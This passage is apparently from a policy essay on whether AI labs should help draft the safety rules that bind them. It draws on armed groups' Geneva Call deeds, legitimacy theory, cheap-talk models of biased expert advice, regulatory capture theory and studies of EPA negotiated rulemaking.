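Geneva Call, the organisation behind the mine pledge, has found a way round states' refusal. Since 2000, it has offered armed groups "deeds of commitment", of which there are now five, on landmines, children, sexual violence, health care and starvation. Geneva Call's *What are the Deeds of Commitment?* explains that, after long talks, a group's political and military leaders sign a deed in the room in Geneva's city hall where states adopted the first Geneva Convention in 1864. Geneva Call countersigns, and the group must let it check compliance. Signing doesn't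 change the group's legal status.

Geneva Call writes its deeds in consultation with humanitarian and legal experts, and an armed group that signs one cannot change the text. The mine deed begins with "WE, the" and a blank for the group's name (Geneva Call, 2023). The group is in the position of a lab that agrees to safety rules but has no part in writing them.

By 2017, 49 armed movements had signed the mine deed, according to Geneva Call's *Adoption of the Mine Ban Convention* (2017). By January 2019, Geneva Call had engaged more than 120 groups, and over 60 of them had signed at least one deed. Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) doesn't update that total, but says the organisation engaged 186 groups during the year and secured 15 new written commitments, a category that includes groups' own declarations as well as deeds.

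Reported compliance is fairly good. Geneva Call's legal adviser said in 2017 that signatories of the mine deed had "mainly respected their commitments", and the organisation says it has never had to repudiate a deed over violations. According to the annual report, an external evaluation in Myanmar found measurable improvements in armed groups' knowledge and behaviour. The report also describes some groups as open to humanitarian norms, although "overall adherence appeared inconsistent".

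Most of this evidence comes from Geneva Call itself, which has an interest in showing that its method works. Each group that signs also needs a clear chain of command and must give Geneva Call's staff direct access to its territory, which rules out many of the groups most likely to break a promise. A group that signs after years of talks may have been ready to give up mines anyway. The evidence therefore can't show that signing causes better behaviour. It does suggest that a group can adopt a rule and largely keep it without having helped to write it, so a lab's willingness to obey may not depend on helping to write the rules either.

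### Shaping the law from outside

Armed groups have also influenced the law of war without being invited to. *Norm Making from the Margins* (van Dijk 2026) studies the National Liberation Front (FLN), which fought France for Algerian independence from 1954 to 1962. Using Algerian, southern African and socialist-state archives, van Dijk argues that the FLN's lawyers challenged the limits of the law of war and developed a model that later armed groups followed.

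Van Dijk's summary, *Recently published*, describes how the FLN held ceremonies to release prisoners of war, and how Red Cross delegates visited the French soldiers it was holding. Lawyers fought its cause in French courts. In 1960 its provisional government declared that it was joining the Geneva Conventions, though no state had asked it to. Mozambican, Palestinian, Vietnamese and South African movements later built on these practices.

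It is harder to prove that the FLN's example changed any particular treaty than to show that other movements imitated it. But the history suggests that a group without a seat can still have influence. A lab can do something similar by adopting a safety practice that no law requires, showing that it is workable, and letting legislators copy it. For example, labs published safety frameworks before California required large developers to do so. Legislators still decide what to keep, and they can demand more than the lab volunteered.

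### What coercion and interests give a company

The argument from coercion starts from the premise that everyone whom a rule coerces should have a say in it, which political philosophers call the all-subjected principle. The argument from interests starts from the premise that everyone whose interests a rule affects should have a say in it, which they call the all-affected principle.

The 2022 chapter objects that the first idea implies too much when applied to customary law. International law binds individuals as well as states and armed groups, so if being bound were enough to earn a say, every person would need the power to create custom. The chapter also argues that one party can have legitimate authority over another without consent or democracy. Inside a democracy, however, the all-subjected principle makes the ordinary demand that people who live under a law can vote for those who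 make it.

Most of the people behind a lab already have a say as voters. Suppose California passes a safety law that binds a lab in San Francisco. The lab's engineers and shareholders who are citizens living in the state could vote for the legislators who passed it. If the lab also gets a seat on the body that writes the detailed rules, the second say probably goes to whoever decides the company's position, usually its chief executive, and not to the engineers. An engineer who thinks a rule is too weak might find her employer using its seat to weaken it further.

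The law treats a company as a person, but that doesn't clearly entitle a lab to a say of its own, separate from its members', in the laws that coerce it. Coercion needs justifying to people because it interferes with how they live their lives, and a company has no life of its own to lead. Its legal responsibilities give it a good claim to clear rules and a fair trial, but not obviously to a vote, and no democracy lets companies vote for its national parliament.

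The all-subjected principle gives a lab a stronger claim when the rule comes from another country. Australia's planned law would bind American companies whose owners and staff mostly can't vote in Australia. But these companies chose to enter the Australian market, much as a tourist chooses to visit France and then has to obey French speed limits. Leaving may be expensive for a company that has built data centres in the country, which strengthens its complaint. Even then, the principle would give a say to the foreign people under the rule, and it is unclear why the company should exercise it for them.

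The all-affected principle includes labs more easily, but it also includes almost everyone else. People in Kenya or Peru have an interest in how labs test a model if an unsafe one could injure them, and if everyone counted equally, the labs would be a handful of voices among billions. A lab might answer that those with more at stake should have more say, since a rule could destroy its business, but the people whom a catastrophe would kill have more at stake than the lab's shareholders.

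Being affected by a decision, even greatly, may not be enough to give someone a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who each propose to the same woman. Her answer matters a great deal to all of them, but none of them gets a vote, because she has the right to decide whom she marries.

### Three sources of legitimacy

A rule can be legitimate in different ways. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people it governs had a say, directly or through representatives they chose. Procedural legitimacy depends on whether the process was open and fair, and output legitimacy depends on whether the rule works. A dictator's food-safety law could have output legitimacy because it works, but lack the other two kinds.

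Industry participation does little for input legitimacy. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal distinguish "democratic agents", which people have authorised to decide on their behalf, from "agents of democracy", which only strengthen values such as transparency and accountability. Citizens authorise the European Parliament by electing it, and the European Commission indirectly, through the governments that appoint its members. They have not authorised tech companies to decide for them. Erman and Furendal argue that a company would lack this authority even if it faithfully passed on the public's concerns.

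A legislature could later authorise an industry body to write the rules, much as states gave the International Committee of the Red Cross a role in monitoring the law of war. Erman and Furendal note that states usually delegate such roles to organisations with moral authority and seldom to companies, whose power comes from the market. They think companies are unlikely to become democratic agents. If a legislature did delegate to labs, the strength of the authorisation would depend heavily on whether the legislature could reject their text and take the power back.

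Companies can contribute more to procedural legitimacy. A lab that publishes its comments and test results lets outsiders check its claims, and would act as an agent of democracy. Erman and Furendal accept that companies could do this as long as their commitments are more than "ethics washing". But fairness also requires that others get a similar chance to contribute. If four labs can spend a year on a draft and a patients' group has two weeks to comment, the labs' involvement makes the process less fair, however helpful they are.

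Labs have their best case under output legitimacy, which judges rules by their results, because they know things that officials don't. Erman and Furendal agree that listening to technical experts might be necessary and that involving companies could produce better rules, though not more democratic ones. At worst, they say, involving companies leads to regulatory capture. They also object to judging AI governance by outcomes alone, because doing so treats the goals as settled. A lab may know best how to reduce the chance that a model escapes its test environment, but that doesn't qualify it to decide how much risk the public should accept, or whether the same regulator should deal with chatbots that harm teenagers.

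### Being heard without holding the pen

Many legal systems protect a weaker form of participation. Under the American Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a regulation must normally publish a proposal, accept written comments from anyone interested, and explain its final rule. The agency doesn't have to agree with the objections it receives, but a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored an important one.

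Congress created that right by statute, and the American constitution guarantees less. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that landowners in Denver were entitled to a hearing before the city charged them for paving their street. Seven years later, it rejected a company's objection that Colorado had raised the tax valuation of all property in Denver by 40% without giving owners a hearing. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, not everyone can have a direct voice in it, and that their protection lies in their power over those who make the rule. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes a similar distinction, guaranteeing people a hearing before an authority takes an *individual* measure against them.

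A frontier AI law falls between the two Denver cases. It is written in general terms, but its thresholds might cover only five companies. A lab could argue that it is more like the owners on one street than the owners in a whole city. That argument seems reasonable when a regulator orders one lab to delay one model, since the decision depends on facts about that lab, which officials may have wrong. It is less convincing for a general duty to report incidents, which would apply equally to any company that later met the thresholds.

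The arguments from coercion, interests and fairness support giving a lab a hearing at most, not letting it write the rule, though the public's representatives may choose to give it a larger role. A hearing protects a lab from decisions based on mistakes about it, while writing the rule gives it power over everyone the rule is supposed to protect. A government can also hear everyone, but if it lets a lab write the text, someone else loses the chance to write it.

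### Where labs differ from armed groups

One argument for involving armed groups in lawmaking, which Roberts and Sivakumaran analyse, is that no state represents them. At a treaty conference, a government is unlikely to make the case for rebels it is fighting. An AI lab, by contrast, usually has a home state that can speak for it. In the negotiations on the Council of Europe's AI convention, the United States pressed for companies to be left out by default, while the companies said little.

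Some armed groups can also claim to speak for people whom nobody else represents. Geneva Call's annual report cites a Red Cross estimate that 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control fully or partly. *A reconsideration of international humanitarian law's procedural fairness* (Janssens, 2024) calls for including groups with "internal legitimacy" in the making of customary law. A group that runs schools and courts with local support might qualify. A lab's customers didn't choose it to represent them in politics.

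Labs also have money and access to politicians. Erman and Furendal note that OpenAI's chief executive privately met American lawmakers and the leaders of several European countries, and that the company lobbied in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act. A lab without a drafting seat can still hire lawyers, fund research and get a meeting with a minister, whereas members of an armed group might be arrested for turning up.

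A government can enforce its rules on a lab in court, but outsiders may have only persuasion to influence armed groups. Although labs are far more respectable, the case for giving them a role in lawmaking is therefore weaker than the case for giving armed groups one.

### Whether labs would obey their own rules better

These differences weaken the compliance argument least, because it doesn't depend on a company deserving a vote. If labs reported problems willingly because they considered the rule sensible and partly their own, the public could be safer than under a stricter rule that labs tried to evade.

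This might work in several ways, which call for different degrees of participation. A rule may be easier to follow because it fits how engineers work, but officials could learn that from comments. A company may keep a promise because breaking it in public would be embarrassing, but for that the company only needs to have signed it. Only a sense of ownership, the feeling that a rule is partly one's own, might require helping to draft it. The political scientist Hyeran Jo, quoted in the 2022 chapter, argues that ownership can turn compliance into a habit, so that rebels police themselves and need less outside supervision.

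There is little evidence on whether armed groups comply more with rules they helped write. The 2017 chapter says that some evidence suggests they do, but that nobody had yet done a comprehensive study. The 2022 chapter casts more doubt on the link. It says that Geneva Call has never met a group that gave its exclusion from lawmaking as a reason to reject humanitarian standards, and that only some Colombian groups still seem to make that argument. Groups break the rules for other reasons, including military advantage, ideology and ignorance of the law. A lab's reasons would be different, but commercial pressure and a low chance of getting caught could easily matter more to it than who wrote the rules.

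To test the argument on labs, researchers would need to compare similar rules that labs did and didn't help to write. The rules would have to be equally strict, since a company may obey its own rule only because the rule is lenient. Somebody outside the labs would have to measure compliance, for example by checking a random sample of internal logs against the incidents that labs reported. The comparison should also separate labs that drafted the rule from labs that only commented on it or signed it. If all of them complied equally well, drafting would have added nothing. Companies that entered the market later would provide another check, since they had no part in writing the rule. Existing research on participation in other industries has often measured lawsuits and the parties' satisfaction, but a company might be satisfied because it got an easy rule.

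Even a real improvement in compliance might not make up for a weaker rule. Suppose labs have 100 serious incidents in a year. A rule that officials wrote covers all 100, and labs report 60 of them. A rule that labs helped to write defines incidents more narrowly and covers only 50, of which they report 48. Compliance is 96% under the second rule, up from 60% under the first, but the regulator learns of 12 fewer incidents.

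## What theory predicts about expertise and capture

Labs also know more about their models than officials do. That would be a reason for governments to involve them even if labs obeyed rules equally well no matter who wrote them.

### The expertise argument

The argument from expertise has four premises:

1. A lab knows facts about its models that a good rule depends on and that officials don't know.
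2. Officials can't learn those facts well enough, or soon enough, in any other way.
3. A lab that takes part will pass on what it knows accurately enough to be useful.
4. The rule gains more from this knowledge than it loses from the lab's attempts to bend it.

If all four are true, shutting labs out makes the rules worse. For example, officials working alone might set a reporting deadline that leaves engineers too little time to investigate.

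Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept much of this. They assume that frontier developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. But they also assume that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so they don't conclude that developers should write the rules. They recommend that legislators begin with broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, while regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply. They also want governments to build expertise urgently, after which the rules should probably become more specific. The assumption about regulators may therefore become less true over time, depending partly on how many experts a government hires.

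The third premise is the most doubtful, because a lab gains more from some answers than from others. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s.

### How much a biased expert can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The advice is "cheap talk", meaning that the sender faces no direct penalty for what it says and the receiver can't check it. For AI safety rules, the sender is a lab and the receiver is a regulator.

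Suppose the regulator is choosing a deadline for reporting incidents. Permissiveness runs from 0, which means reporting at once, to 1, which means reporting within 30 days. The safe level is the point on this scale that would serve the public best. A shorter deadline would produce too many mistaken reports, and a longer one would leave dangers unreported for too long. The lab knows the safe level, but the regulator knows only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

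The regulator wants the rule to match the safe level, while the lab wants it to be more permissive by a fixed amount, *b*. If *b* is 0.1, the lab wants three days more than is best for the public. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and the one it wants, so missing by six days is four times as bad as missing by three.

The lab can't credibly give an exact number. If the regulator believed whatever it heard, a lab that knew the safe deadline was 15 days would say 18. A regulator that expected this would subtract three days, so the lab would say 21, and so on.

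But a vaguer statement can be credible. *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the solution for *b* = 0.1. The lab can credibly say only whether the safe level is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The regulator then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 (four and a half days) for "low" and 0.65 (nineteen and a half days) for "high".

The lab has no reason to lie in either message. If the safe level is 0.2, the lab wants a rule of 0.3. The strict rule of 0.15 is closer to that than the loose rule of 0.65, so the lab admits that the safe level is low. If the safe level is 0.3, the lab wants a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both rules. At any higher safe level, it prefers the loose rule.

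This crude advice is still useful. Without it, the regulator would choose the midpoint of 15 days, with a mean squared error (the average of the squared misses) of about 0.083. The advice reduces that error to about 0.031, and the typical miss falls from about nine days to about five.

The advice gets worse as the bias grows, because the cut between "low" and "high" is at ½ − 2*b*. When *b* reaches 0.25, the cut is at 0, so the lab would say "high" whatever the safe level was and the regulator would learn nothing from its advice.

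Longer discussions help only a little. Wolitzky describes a two-stage conversation in which the lab first says whether the safe level is above 0.2. Talks then continue with probability 5/9, and if they do, the lab says whether the level is above 0.4. The risk that talks will end early makes the lab more willing to admit to a low level at the start. But at *b* = 0.1, the longer conversation lowers the mean squared error only from 0.031 to 0.030.

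### Letting the lab write the rule

The regulator could instead let the lab choose the deadline. The lab would then use everything it knows but always set the deadline too late by *b*. The mean squared error would be *b*², which is 0.01 when *b* is 0.1, or about a third of the error under advice. This suggests that a regulator who trusts a lab enough to ask for its advice should perhaps let it write the rule.

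In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) reaches this conclusion in a more general setting. He finds that someone in charge does better by delegating a decision to a better-informed agent than by asking the agent for advice, as long as the conflict of interest between them isn't too large relative to the uncertainty about what to do.

The table below compares the errors for the deadline example. In the last column, the regulator also sets a ceiling on how permissive a rule the lab may choose. When *b* is below 0.5, Wolitzky gives the best ceiling as 1 − *b*, or 27 days when *b* is 0.1.

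| Lab's bias, *b* | Regulator ignores the lab | Lab advises | Lab writes the rule | Lab writes the rule under a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (3 days) | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 (6 days) | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 (9 days) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 (15 days) | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

At *b* = 0.3, a lab with complete freedom does more harm than the regulator would do by guessing. This assumes the lab can go past the end of the scale, for example by choosing 39 days when the safe deadline is 30. If a statute caps the deadline at 30 days, the error is 0.072 and delegation narrowly beats guessing. Lowering the cap to 21 days reduces the error to 0.054. A legislature that plans to let labs fill in the details should therefore set firm outer limits first.

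The case for delegation also depends on how little the regulator knows. If officials already knew that the safe deadline was between 10 and 16 days, they could choose 13 and have a mean squared error of only about 0.003. Letting a lab with a three-day bias write the rule would then make the error about three times as large. An unbiased outside expert could also be more useful than the lab while knowing less. If the expert could tell only whether the safe level was above or below 0.5, the error would be 0.021, which is lower than with the lab's advice at *b* = 0.1. An expert who could place it in the correct quarter of the scale would reduce the error to 0.005, which is lower than if the lab wrote the rule.

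Dessein's finding on vetoes is less favorable to proposals like Google's, in which an industry body would write rules that a federal agency could veto. He finds that keeping a veto usually makes the person in charge worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. One reason could be that an agent who fears a veto proposes what will get approved instead of acting on what it knows. But Dessein is concerned with the quality of decisions, and a veto may still be worth keeping in a democracy so that elected officials remain responsible for the law. The conflict of interest in frontier AI may also be extreme enough for a veto to help.

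### How large the bias would be

Nobody has measured *b* for an AI lab. It probably depends heavily on how much of the harm from an accident the lab would have to pay for.

Suppose the lab's profit rises steadily as the rule loosens, while the expected harm grows with the square of how far the rule goes past some harmless level. A regulator who weighs all the profit against all the harm chooses the safe level. The lab counts all the profit but only the share of the harm that it pays for, *s*, so its bias, *b*, is proportional to 1/*s* − 1. If the lab pays for all the harm, it wants what the regulator wants. If *b* is 0.1 when the lab pays for half the harm, it rises to 0.3 when the lab pays for a quarter and to 0.9 when it pays for a tenth. In that case, a lab that pays for half the harm can give credible advice, but one that pays for a quarter can't.

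Most of the harm from a serious AI accident would fall on people outside the company. A company also can't pay out more than it has. If a lab worth $100 billion caused a trillion dollars of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost. But a catastrophe would also endanger the lab's staff, and even a small accident could drive away customers or provoke much harsher laws. These risks make the bias smaller than a comparison of profits and damages would suggest, but it is hard to know by how much.

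Legislators can change the labs' bias, for example by making labs liable for more of the harm they cause or requiring them to carry insurance. This might improve the labs' advice as well as their behaviour.

A regulator who can't tell how biased a lab is has more reason to be careful about delegating to it. If *b* is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, the average error from letting the lab write the rule is 0.02, twice what it would be if *b* were known to be 0.1.

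The bias also varies from question to question. A lab that must run one of two tests that cost the same has little reason to lie about which catches more dangerous behaviour. Wolitzky gives a similar example of a seller who doesn't care which of two goods the buyer chooses, as long as the buyer chooses one. The seller can credibly say which is better, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and benefits both sides. Regulators may therefore learn more by asking labs to rank safety measures than by asking how strict a rule should be. But Wolitzky questions how robust such results are. If one test were slightly cheaper, a lab might recommend it even if the other worked better.

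### Checkable evidence and rival experts

Sobel and Crawford's result depends on the regulator being unable to check what the lab tells it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with an earlier one, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which an expert can withhold information but can't lie.

This small change can make a large difference. Suppose each lab's logs prove what deadline would be safe for it, and every lab wants a long one. A lab whose logs support 28 days will hand them over. The regulator can then assume that any lab that stays silent has a safe deadline below 28 days, so a lab at 25 has a reason to show its logs too, or the regulator may suspect its safe deadline is even shorter. The same reasoning applies to labs with progressively shorter deadlines, until nearly every lab has disclosed its logs.

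For this to work, the regulator must know that the evidence exists, and the lab must be unable to forge it or select only the convenient parts. If a lab shows the regulator its ten slowest investigations out of a hundred, the regulator may be misled even if every log is genuine. A lab could also avoid running a test whose result it might not like. A rule that requires certain tests, and lets outsiders repeat them, would make both tactics harder. Penalties for false statements could also help, since the risk of a fine gives the lab a reason not to lie.

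A regulator could also consult a second expert, which in theory can work even if both are biased. Suppose the lab wants a looser rule and a campaign group a stricter one, and both know the safe level. The regulator asks each for that level, adopts their answer if they agree, and otherwise chooses an extreme rule that both would hate. Both may then prefer to tell the truth.

No sensible regulator would behave like this, because two honest experts can disagree by mistake. Wolitzky says that such arrangements don't seem very robust. If experts occasionally err and their biases are large enough, the regulator can't count on the full truth about a single quantity such as a deadline. The full truth is easier to get when a decision has several aspects, because each expert can report on the aspects where it has no stake. Even then, complete honesty is an extreme result. Wolitzky expects a regulator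 with several advisers to learn only part of the truth, and notes that economists have done little work on this case.

The second expert must also know enough to detect the first expert's exaggerations. A campaign group that has never seen a lab's logs can say that 15 days seems too long, but it can't show that investigations take only four. Another lab would know more, but it would also want lenient duties.

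The most knowledgeable adviser may not be the best choice. In the model in *Advice and Competence* (2025), government leaders face a trade-off between more frequent and more informative advice, and they sometimes prefer an adviser of limited competence.

### Regulation as something an industry acquires

So far the regulator has been honest and has wanted only to match the safe level. Theories of capture drop that assumption.

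The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry wants things that only the state can provide, such as subsidies or limits on new competitors. Politicians want votes and money, which an organised industry can supply. Stigler noted, for example, that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which oversaw American airlines, had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

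The public often loses contests over regulation because each person has too little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 300 million people one dollar each and gives five companies $60 million each. Hardly anyone will spend an afternoon fighting for a dollar, but each company can afford a team of lobbyists. Companies that don't exist yet are in an even worse position, since they have no one to send to a hearing.

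Stigler's theory explains why an industry might want regulation, but it is worse at predicting when the industry will lose. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 over the objections of most large carriers. AI companies also disagree about what they want from the state, such as whether a regulator should review models before release.

Capture can therefore make a rule too weak for the companies that helped write it, too strict for their rivals, or both. Suppose a law requires every developer to pay an approved auditor $5 million, but lets auditors check only whether a company followed its own safety policy. The fee would equal half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million, but only 0.025% of the revenue of a lab that brings in $20 billion. The lab could also satisfy the auditor by writing an easy policy.

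A regulator that tries to correct for a lab's bias needs to know, on each question, whether the lab would benefit from a stricter or a more lenient rule. Expecting labs to ask for lenient rules, it might make every rule a little stricter than they suggest. But when a rule would mainly burden a lab's rivals, the lab may already have asked for one that is too strict, and the correction would make it worse.

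### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in the 1980s that companies often have sincere allies when they seek favorable rules, though Stigler's account can give the impression that they win by bargaining with politicians in private. When some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales, Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also suited the bootleggers.

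The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this idea to AI. It casts groups that campaign for AI safety as the Baptists and the large AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere and that people in the industry may share their concerns. But it argues that the costs of the resulting rules tend to fall hardest on small firms and new entrants, whatever anyone intended.

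R Street gives two reasons why AI companies might want such rules. Some may expect harsher regulation if they stay out of politics, but R Street thinks it more likely that they want the state to protect them from competition. Leadership in AI has moved among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and R Street estimates that prices, adjusted for quality, have fallen about 80% since 2023.

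R Street also sees the companies' knowledge as a route to capture. Lawmakers who don't understand complex models must rely on industry experts, who can define legal categories so that the costs fall on somebody else. R Street cites research on AI capture that lists this knowledge gap among the industry's weaknesses, along with public alarm about the technology. Lawmakers who need the labs' help because they don't understand the models are therefore also less able to notice when that help is self-serving.

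Someone can accept this account and still support a safety rule. Bootleggers' profits don't prove that Sunday closing was bad for the public. Similarly, a testing requirement that protects large labs from competition might also prevent a disaster, which could justify some loss of competition. The main question is whether another rule would give the same protection while burdening small companies less.

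R Street's remedy is "private ordering", in which insurers, certifiers and industry bodies compete to govern AI. It argues that a certifier which approved unsafe models would lose credibility and customers. But competition disciplines a certifier only if its mistakes hurt its customers. A lab's customers may be happy with a model that is useful to them and dangerous to others. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as an example of private governance that works, yet before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that issued mortgage securities paid these agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed.

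### Capture through a shared outlook

Officials can also come to favour an industry without striking a bargain with it. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this "cultural capture". Regulators may adopt an industry's views because they identify with the people in it, admire them, or talk to them more than to anyone else.

Suppose the five experts an official trusts most on AI all work at labs or used to. They tell her a certain test is impractical. They aren't lying, but none of them has tried very hard to make the test practical, because their employers never needed it. She may take their assumption for a technical fact. In research interviews about AI policy, experts describe several channels of influence like this one.

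This is harder to fix than bribery because the official hasn't done anything wrong, and a ban on gifts wouldn't change her mind. A ban on hiring people from labs might, but the regulator would lose much of the expertise it needs. Schuett and colleagues' advice to build up regulatory capacity is more useful if it includes training people who have never worked in industry.

Cultural capture can favour campaigners as well as industry. Officials who spend most of their time with campaigners may adopt their assumptions, and R Street worries that safety groups have already narrowed how lawmakers think about AI.

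### Whether labs can resist the profit motive

The Nonlinear Library's *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance* (2024), a recording of an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI labs' bias is not small. Labs often say that they are unlike ordinary companies because their founders worried about the dangers of AI from the start. If they are right, the bias could be small.

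The essay argues that even a lab with sincere leaders must act as though it wanted to maximise profit. Training the best models takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, which only large technology companies and investors can supply, and they expect a return. A lab that gave up profits for safety would lose its funding to a less careful rival. The essay concludes that governments should treat the labs' policy work as ordinary corporate lobbying. It also opposes turning a company's own safety policy into law, because legislators would then start from what the company was willing to accept.

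One reply is that safety is often profitable, since customers want reliable models. The essay accepts this, but adds that a company in a race may profit from taking larger risks to be first. It also considers technical safety research inside labs valuable, and directs its criticism at their policy work.

The labs' public disagreements are also hard to reconcile with the essay's argument. If the need for profit fully determined a lab's position, companies with similar businesses should ask for similar laws. But the disagreement isn't strong evidence of good faith either. Anthropic may have asked for stronger regulation out of real concern, but it may also have expected to meet strict rules more easily than its competitors.

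The essay's premise also does not support its most sceptical conclusions. A company that seeks profit is biased, but a biased expert can still give useful advice when the bias is modest, especially when others can check its evidence. Even if the essay is right about labs' motives, governments would have good reason to question labs closely but little reason to stop listening to them. The essay's argument is stronger against letting labs write the rules.

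### Giving a third party a seat

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulation works better when officials and companies cooperate. A company that trusts its regulator will admit small mistakes early, and a regulator that trusts the company can spend its time on worse offenders. But the long relationships that build this trust also make capture easier. Governments can rotate officials or limit their discretion to prevent capture, but both measures make trust harder to build.

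They propose tripartism, which gives a public-interest group a formal role beside the regulator and the company. The group would see all the information the regulator sees and take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company. It could also sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

Suppose a regulator quietly agrees that a lab needn't report incidents in which a model escaped its test environment but did no damage. The public might never find out. Under tripartism, however, the public interest group would see the logs and could object in the meeting where the regulator and the lab made the agreement. If the regulator ignored the objection, the group could take the lab to court itself. The lab would therefore gain little from capturing the regulator unless it also captured the group.

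Tripartism also addresses biased advice, because the group can act as a second expert with different interests. It needs access to the regulator's information to do this. AI labs would probably object that their logs contain trade secrets or instructions for misusing a model. The group could accept strict confidentiality, but then it couldn't tell the public much about what it had seen.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognise that a firm could capture the third party too. Their main answer is to make the position contestable, so that a rival group can replace one that has become too friendly with industry. This is easier in workplace safety, where the people in danger can elect a union representative and vote her out. The International Labour Organization, where unions and employers vote beside governments, likewise depends on workers already having organisations. The people an unsafe AI model might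 hurt have no union, and if the regulator chooses who represents them, a captured regulator can choose a group friendly to industry.

Labs also have many ways to win over a group without paying it. The Nonlinear Library's essay notes that labs' policy teams often recruit from safety organisations, and that many campaigners see a job at a lab as a good career step. A researcher who hopes to be hired may soften her criticism. A group may also depend on a lab for early access to its models. A captured group could be worse than no group at all, because the regulator would take its agreement with the lab as independent confirmation.

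Even an independent safety group guards against only one kind of capture. It has good reason to oppose rules that are too weak for the large labs, but may welcome rules that are too strict for their small competitors. Start-ups and open-source developers would be better at spotting rules that are too strict, though they have their own reasons to want weak ones. A government could give both safety groups and small developers a seat, pay for their experts through a compulsory levy on the labs, and bar their representatives from joining a lab for a few years afterwards. This ban would shrink the already small number of qualified people.

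## What studies of industry participation have measured

Researchers have tested parts of this theory, mostly on American environmental rules. Much of the evidence comes from negotiated rulemaking, a US procedure in which an agency and the affected parties bargain over the text of a rule before the agency proposes it. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* describes participants weighing their priorities and making trade-offs until they have a draft they can all accept.

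In negotiated rulemaking, an agency sets up a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff. A draft needs everyone's agreement unless the committee unanimously chooses a looser standard. If the committee agrees, the agency normally proposes the committee's text and then takes public comments as usual. Each company on the committee therefore helps write the draft and can usually block consensus, but the agency can still write a rule without consensus. Supporters promised that this process would bring faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

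### How long the rules took

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) examined both promises. Federal agencies had finished only 35 negotiated rules by the end of 1996, less than 0.1% of the rules they issued over the period. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had finished 12 of them, more than any other agency, so Coglianese used the EPA for his comparisons.

An earlier study had found that four negotiated EPA rules took an average of 778 days, about eleven months less than the 1,108-day average for the agency's more substantial rules in general. Coglianese counted all twelve negotiated rules and got an average of 1,013 days, a saving of about three months. Even that saving may not be real, because he measured from the date the EPA announced a negotiation, which leaves out the preparation. For the four rules in the earlier study, his method gave an average 131 days shorter than the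 EPA's internal files did.

Philip Harter, the lawyer who did the most to develop negotiated rulemaking, rejected these figures. *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) summarises his argument that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as completed. By Harter's own count, negotiation cut rulemaking time by about 32%.

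There are so few rules that one or two slow ones can account for most of a disagreement this large. The table shows the average recalculated from the dates that Coglianese lists, except in the first row, which uses the EPA's internal dates.

| Negotiated EPA rules counted | Average days | Compared with 1,108 days |
|---|---|---|
| The four in the earlier study | 778 | 30% shorter |
| All twelve | 1,013 | 9% shorter |
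| Without the farmworker pesticide rule | 876 | 21% shorter |
| Without that rule or the equipment-leaks rule | 781 | 30% shorter |
| All twelve, plus three unfinished rules | 1,129 | 2% longer |

The farmworker rule took almost seven years, and one party walked out of the talks. The equipment-leaks rule took five years, partly because Congress amended the Clean Air Act and the EPA folded the rule into a larger one. Harter blamed that delay on events outside the negotiation. Coglianese answered that such events also delay ordinary rules, and that the 1,108-day average for ordinary rules includes those delays.

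Coglianese's approach is more useful to an official deciding whether to negotiate, because she can't know in advance which talks will collapse. But a sample of twelve rules is too small to rule out a moderate time saving. Elapsed time also understates the work of negotiating. According to a 1987 EPA report, the managers who negotiated for the agency spent far more time on those talks than they normally would on a single rule.

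### Whether anyone sued

Coglianese checked court and agency records and found 411 court challenges to the 1,568 rules that the EPA issued from 1987 to 1991, or 26%. For 220 significant rules under two major statutes, the rate was 35%. Officials and scholars had repeated for years that 80% of EPA rules ended up in court, and a White House review claimed that negotiation had reduced the figure to 20%. Coglianese traced the 80% to speeches by a former head of the EPA and found no analysis behind it.

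Coglianese found that opponents challenged six of the EPA's twelve negotiated rules, so negotiation apparently didn't prevent lawsuits. It is less clear that negotiation encouraged them, because if each rule had the same 35% chance of a challenge as other significant rules, six or more of the twelve would end up in court about one time in five by chance.

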